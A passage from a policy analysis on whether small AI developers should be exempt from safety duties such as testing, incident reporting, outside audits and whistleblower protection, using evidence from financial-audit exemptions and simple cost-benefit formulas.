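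Large developers have published more about safety, but they fall short too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found the whole industry opaque in key areas, and the experts who commented on its draft complained that outside evaluators lack agreed standards and struggle to get access to models.

Size alone may not explain the difference, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are also Chinese companies that release their models' parameters, and either fact might affect what they publish. Government testers also choose models that are likely to be among the most capable. They picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for the British comparison because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking. A company like Arcee could publish nothing about the dangers of its models for years without any government testing those models, so there is very little evidence on how the typical small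 developer behaves.

### Matching the measure to the harm

*The California Report* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by some conventional measures, such as staff numbers. It also compares the quantities a law might use as thresholds by when a developer can know each one.

| Measure | What it tracks best | When a developer knows it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the year ends | Capable models from companies like Z.ai |
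| Computing power | Which developers may reach a new ability first | Before training | Efficient models, copies and fine-tuned versions |
| Tested ability | Misuse for hacking or weapons, and loss of control | After training | Harm from less capable models, as alleged at Character.AI |
| Number of users | Harm to individual users, and disruption if a widely used model fails | After release | Models that people download and run themselves |

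The total harm to individual users is roughly the number of users multiplied by the risk to each. At a hypothetical rate of one user in a million seriously harmed each year, a chatbot with 20 million users would harm 20 people a year, and one with 10,000 users would harm one person every 100 years. The type of user also matters, because children face more risk than adults.

A user threshold can still be too high. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar threshold for chatbots would not have covered Character.AI, which had about 20 million users in total.

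The number of users is a much worse guide to the danger of deliberate misuse. One attacker is enough to cause harm, and attackers look for a model that is capable of the task and won't refuse, however few other people use it. The best measure is the model's score on tests for the dangerous ability, with its safeguards removed if its parameters are public. These tests also have to cover fine-tuned versions, or a start-up that removes the safeguards from another firm's model will escape the safety duties.

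If the full duty depends on a model's tested ability, a small developer has to run at least some tests to find out whether the duty applies to it. This brings back part of the fixed cost that an exemption was meant to save. It also rewards a developer for choosing tests on which its model does badly, as Yew and colleagues warned. A threshold based on computing power avoids both problems, but one set at 10^25 operations would already have missed Kimi K2.5, which was about as capable as models trained with 10 to 90 times as much computing power.

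None of these harms is closely related to a developer's revenue. A company with low revenue may still have 20 million users, or a model that strangers can use to produce attacks for $1,000 each.

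## What the financial evidence implies for AI evaluation and reporting duties

The financial exemptions differ in what they removed and in how well anyone could observe the result. Both differences affect how much evidence each case provides about AI.

| Duty removed, and for whom | Outcome measured | Finding | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor attestation, US listed companies with a float below $75 million | Hidden control weaknesses and later profits (Ge and colleagues) | Operating performance $719 million lower, fees $388 million lower | Moderate: the researchers had to estimate which companies misreported |
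| Attestation, newly listed US companies | Material restatements (SEC) | 4.0% a year, against 2.7% at mid-sized companies with attestations | Weak: these companies are also younger |
| Attestation, low-revenue US listed companies | Disclosed weaknesses, misstatements and abnormal accruals (McCallen and colleagues) | No sign of worsening | Good comparison group, but too few companies to reveal a modest rise in errors |
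| Management assessment and attestation, US banks with $500 million to $1 billion in assets | Failures in the 2008 crisis (Jin and colleagues) | More failures among banks that had grown into the exempt range | Moderate: failures are hard to hide, but fast growth is risky anyway |
| Some capital, cash and supervision rules, large US banks | Risk-taking (Chronopoulos and colleagues) | Released banks took more risk | Moderate: the data end before interest rates rose |
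| The whole audit, small Swedish companies | Sales, and auditors' reports to the authorities (Riksrevisionen) | Sales almost 10% lower after four years, and far fewer reports | Weak on tax evasion, because owners chose whether to drop the audit; better on lost reports |
| The whole audit, small Norwegian companies | Faults found by tax inspectors (Downing and Langli) | Compliance could fall, except where an outside accountant prepared the accounts | Moderate: inspectors checked both groups, but owners chose |

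Exempt firms saved money in every case where researchers measured the savings, and most firms dropped the check once they could. Where researchers found damage, it came mainly from a minority of firms, such as banks that had grown quickly on risky loans. An exemption can therefore look harmless at the typical firm and still be costly overall.

The first and third rows of the table conflict most. Ge and colleagues found losses larger than the savings in fees, while McCallen and colleagues found no deterioration. The companies exempted in 2020 had recent attestations, and the SEC had chosen them partly because companies with low revenue have simple accounts. Perhaps an exemption does less harm when its threshold measures a cause of the problem the rule is meant to prevent, as revenue does for accounting errors. That lesson would be useful for AI rules, but the evidence is thin, since the later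 study could easily have missed a small increase in errors.

### Matching financial duties to AI duties

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like accounting firms. The main parts of Section 404 have counterparts in AI law. A management assessment resembles a developer's own safety report, an auditor's attestation resembles an outside evaluation, and a restatement resembles a corrected safety claim. Public float determines which companies have the full duties, as revenue and computing power do in AI law.

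Managers who assess their financial controls must say whether there is a material weakness, while a developer writing a safety report mostly chooses its own questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. Two developers can therefore both call their models acceptably safe and mean different things. People also disagree about how large a change in a model should trigger a new review.

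An exempt American listed company still keeps its ordinary audit, but a developer in California's lower tier has no required outside check and doesn't need a safety framework. In that respect the developer is more like a small Swedish company, which lost its whole audit, so studies of attestation probably understate what the Californian exemption removes.

Outside evaluation of AI is much less established than financial auditing. According to GAO, the PCAOB can punish the auditors it inspects, but AI evaluators have no such overseer. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and that most assessments were done once, on models that developers update often. Financial auditors miss many weak controls despite having standards and inspectors, so early AI audits will probably miss more.

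The comparison is weakest for restatements. Listed companies must correct material errors in public, so researchers can count the corrections. AI developers have no general duty to correct a safety claim that turns out to be wrong. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that learns more about an incident "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. From 2029 a state agency will publish anonymous, combined yearly figures on incidents. Researchers won't be able to use these to judge the threshold unless the agency separates small developers from large ones.

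Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to judge a safety duty by counting them. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1 in 500 chance of causing one in a given year, and a safety duty halves that chance. The expected number falls from one every 25 years to one every 50. No difference-in-differences study could detect that drop before the technology had changed completely. Researchers would need a more frequent outcome, such as the share of safety reports whose results an outsider can't reproduce by repeating the tests. A state could repeat the tests on a random sample of AI models from developers of every size, much as Norway's tax inspectors checked a sample of companies.

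Public float also has a closer link to harm than revenue does. It measures the money that outside investors have at stake if the accounts are wrong. Those investors can pay less for the shares of a company without an attestation. The victim of a cyberattack can't penalize the developer of the model that helped the attacker in this way, and may never have heard of the developer. So if small developers decline to buy outside tests, that is even weaker evidence of the tests' value to society than low take-up is of the value of attestations. Bank rules are a better comparison on this point, because a failing bank also passes losses to people who had no say in its decisions.

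### Outside AI auditing in 2026

The field has grown quickly from a low base. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, which they define as involving deep access to a company's private information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. At the highest, the auditor examines the whole organisation and can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

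One of the authors, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, started a non-profit in January 2026 to press for such audits (Fortune, 2026). In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on outside evaluation in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published a plan for the wider market a year earlier, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In October the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would help develop good practice that might later become formal standards, but would not try to impose requirements.

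AI companies have agreed to hire auditors before the standards are ready. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to have outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set dates in January for standards on controlling their models. In finance, the standard came before the audits. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, and the board adopted a standard for control audits in 2004, the year the duty began. Even so, the first years were expensive, and the board replaced the standard in 2007. Early AI audits are likely to be expensive too, which is a reason not to start with the smallest companies.

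Two people who sell audits have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favour established firms, but buyers who can't judge an audit's quality tend to choose on price.

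In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice told legislators that a compulsory audit was impossible to comply with, because there were no recognised standards, methods or certified auditors, and that start-ups would suffer most. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028, that the law will encourage people to develop the methods, and that the audit is modest because it checks a company against its own framework.

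The reply is mostly convincing. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if people disagree about which tests are best. NetChoice's point about start-ups is wrong about the audit itself, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need one. But the audit is somewhat broader than the reply suggests. The act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, which brings the audit closer to attestation. Auditors have no common standard for judging those controls, so their early opinions on different companies will be hard to compare.

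Auditor independence will also be difficult. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may threaten its independence. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. More clients would help, and some of them could be small developers. A wide exemption could therefore keep the AI audit profession from growing. Sweden found that exempting small companies shrank its audit profession.

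Auditors also have less experience with the models that many small developers make. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say that only part of their plan suits open-weight ones. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### A harm that does not grow with the firm

Bradford's formula assumes that a rule's benefit grows with the firm's size, which implies that the smallest firms are not worth regulating. Some AI harms don't depend on the developer's size. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the damage is the same whether its developer has 30 staff or 30,000.

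Let h be the yearly value of the harm that a duty prevents at one developer, whatever the developer's size. The duty pays when

h > F + vS

where F + vS is the cost of complying, as before. The value of h depends on three things:

h = chance of the harm without the duty × share of that chance the duty removes × size of the harm

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and testing would halve that chance. A duty to test would then lower the chance by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $1 million a year. The table uses the same invented costs as the first example, a fixed $200,000 plus 0.01% of revenue.

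| Yearly chance of a $1 billion harm that the duty removes | Value of the duty (h) | Net result, revenue of $20 million | Net result, revenue of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | +$798,000 | +$600,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | $250,000 | +$48,000 | −$150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | −$102,000 | −$300,000 |

Small size no longer favours an exemption. In the middle row, the duty is worth imposing only on the small developer, because it can comply for less. In practice, the large developer's h would usually be higher, because it would have a more dangerous model and many more users.

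Most developers cause some harm of each kind. A chatbot company may hurt individual users, in numbers that grow with its audience, and also run a small risk of catastrophe. With b as the harm prevented per dollar of revenue, the duty pays when h + bS exceeds F + vS. If h is larger than F, and b is at least as large as v, there should be no size threshold at all. If h is smaller than F, the threshold becomes

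S* = (F − h) / (b − v)

With b at 0.1% of revenue, as before, and h at $100,000, the threshold falls from $222 million to $111 million.

This formula's weakness is that its answer depends on whether a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart. But a regulator can still rank developers by h, and test results are a better guide to it than company accounts. If a company's model fails every hacking test, its h for cyberattacks is close to zero. A company whose model turns published software fixes into working attacks has a higher h.

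The formula also treats each developer separately, which is wrong for deliberate misuse. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models. Nine find a dangerous ability and add safeguards, while the tenth is exempt and does no testing. An attacker will use the tenth model, so the other nine have spent $1.8 million a year for very little protection against misuse. Extending the duty to the tenth developer, for another $200,000, could make the law effective. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditing only some companies leaves the public exposed to the "industry's weakest links".

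The same reasoning can favour an exemption. If an eleventh model is just as capable, has no safeguards and comes from a country the law can't reach, covering the tenth developer will prevent little misuse. Coverage will still reduce accidents, such as the developer losing control of its own model, because another company's model doesn't affect that risk.

### Firms that never start

A duty can also cost society the products of companies that decide not to start. Let D be the yearly value lost this way, divided among the companies that do start and comply. The condition becomes

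h > F + vS + D

Suppose the duty causes one of 50 people planning an AI company to give up, and the missing company would have been worth $10 million a year to its customers, after subtracting what they would have paid and any harm it would have caused. Spreading that loss over the other 49 companies makes D about $204,000. The total cost for a company with $20 million in revenue doubles to about $406,000, so the duty has to remove a chance of about 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 5,000. If five of the 50 gave up, D would be about $1.1 million, and even a reduction of 1 in 1,000 would not be enough.

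No one has measured D for AI safety duties. The best hint from data protection is the survey in which one in eleven German app developers had decided not to launch a finished app, but an app can cost very little to make. The hypothetical $450,000 bill for a safety plan, tests and reports is trivial next to a $139 million training run and about 6% of the $8 million that Kimi K2.5's computing may have cost. For a start-up adapting someone else's model on a $1 million budget, the bill could determine whether the company exists. D is therefore likely to be largest for developers with cheap models, many of which pose little catastrophic risk. If cheap models become dangerous, lawmakers will face high D and high h at the same companies.

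### Which duties a small developer should have

The comparison gives a different result for each duty because the duties' fixed costs differ so much. Here, a "small developer" is one with revenue below a threshold like California's.

Small developers should not be exempt from reporting incidents. The duty costs a company almost nothing until something goes wrong, and the report itself is short. Illinois asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The clearest damage from Sweden's exemption of small firms was that the authorities stopped receiving reports, and AI regulators have few other ways to learn of an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports incident reporting because it reveals harms that pre-release tests missed.

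The three state laws fine only large developers for failing to report. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, would give small developers a reason to comply without bankrupting them. Illinois also lets the public report incidents, which helps when a company has no one assigned to report them.

**Published safety plans.** A simpler plan suits small developers better than an exemption. Research on Section 404 suggests that a company's own assessment of its internal controls provides much of the benefit of an audit of those controls at much lower cost. Those companies still had their financial statements audited, though, so a developer's unaudited plan will probably be less reliable.

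Developers could report on a two-page form which dangerous abilities they tested for, what they found and what result would stop a release. They should also report whether anyone outside the company tested the model. GAO notes that since 2020 the SEC's annual report form has had a box showing whether a company has an auditor's attestation. A similar box for AI models would cost almost nothing and would let customers see which developers had no outside test.

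Any developer whose model might be dangerous should test it, whatever the developer's revenue, and the state should help with the cost. A short screening test can largely identify which models might be dangerous, so that not every developer has to pay for full tests. A $20,000 screening test is worth doing wherever it removes a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $1 billion harm. If ten small developers screen their models and one has to go on to full tests costing $100,000, together they spend $300,000 instead of the $1 million that full tests for all ten would cost.

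A public body should write the screening test and keep some questions private, because developers could otherwise train on them. It should also repeat the test on a few models each year. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model could test only the abilities and safeguards its changes might have affected, if the original developer shares its test results.

**Outside tests and audits** have the highest fixed cost, the fewest suppliers and the least settled methods. Delaying them makes sense for most small developers, because prices should fall as auditors gain experience and standards appear. The law should state when the delay ends. The United States postponed the attestation duty for small companies for years and then abolished it, and the same could happen to an audit duty delayed "until standards are ready". Ending the delay two or three years after the duty begins for large developers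 would be reasonable, though the evidence doesn't establish an exact number.

Developers that release the parameters of a highly capable model should not get this delay, since nobody can withdraw such a model later. A government institute could test it before release at public expense. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 came too late for this. Regulators could also have the power to order an outside test at a particular developer, as Norway's tax authorities can order an audit.

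A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Auditors would then depend less on the developers they assess. The fund could also cover small developers. If ten of them each needed a $150,000 evaluation, six large companies could pay for all ten with $250,000 each, or 0.05% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The large companies should not choose which rivals get tested. Legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, which *The California Report* recommends, would be a cheaper form of help.

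Exempting small developers from whistleblower rules would save them almost nothing, because a company complies mainly by not punishing employees who report problems. The present rules in Illinois fit small companies badly because they protect employees who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and a company with 30 staff may have nobody in that role. The protection should cover anyone who works on the model. Small developers can reasonably go without the anonymous internal channel that large ones must set up, since colleagues in a tiny team would easily guess who had complained. An outside hotline works better, and Illinois lets covered staff use one run by its attorney general.

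### The case for a wide exemption

Supporters of a wide exemption can point out that the study with the best comparison group found no harm from one. They can add that outside AI audits are unproven, so requiring them would impose a known cost for an uncertain benefit. Companies that never start because of that cost would not appear in the statistics, and the large developers that remained would face less competition.

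They also have an argument specific to AI. New dangerous abilities have mostly appeared first at the largest developers. If those companies test thoroughly and report what they find, governments will know what small developers' models will probably be able to do some months later. Repeating the tests at every small company would then add little knowledge about abilities, but it would still matter for checking safeguards, because a model that matches an older rival's hacking skill may refuse far fewer requests.

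There is also a political case for exemptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. If legislators will impose duties on large developers only when small ones are exempt, the exemption may be worth accepting. That compromise carries a risk, though, because California's legislators dropped the audit for large developers as well.

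### The case for no exemption

One argument against exempting small developers is that people harmed by a model are no better off because a small company made it. A single exempt developer can also undo much of what other developers achieve against misuse. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. Exemptions also tend to grow. The SEC's 2026 proposal, for example, would in effect raise a float limit from $75 million to $2 billion. And because exempt companies produce fewer records, the evidence needed to end an exemption may never appear.

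This argument is persuasive for developers of highly capable models but fails as a rule for all developers. If 10,000 small companies build or adapt AI models, a duty that costs each of them $200,000 a year would cost $2 billion a year in total. It would have to prevent two $1 billion disasters every year to pay for itself, and most of those companies' models could not contribute to even one. *The California Report* advises lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. Basing the threshold on a model's tested abilities instead of its developer's revenue would answer most of the objections to an exemption and still exempt nearly all of the 10,000 companies.
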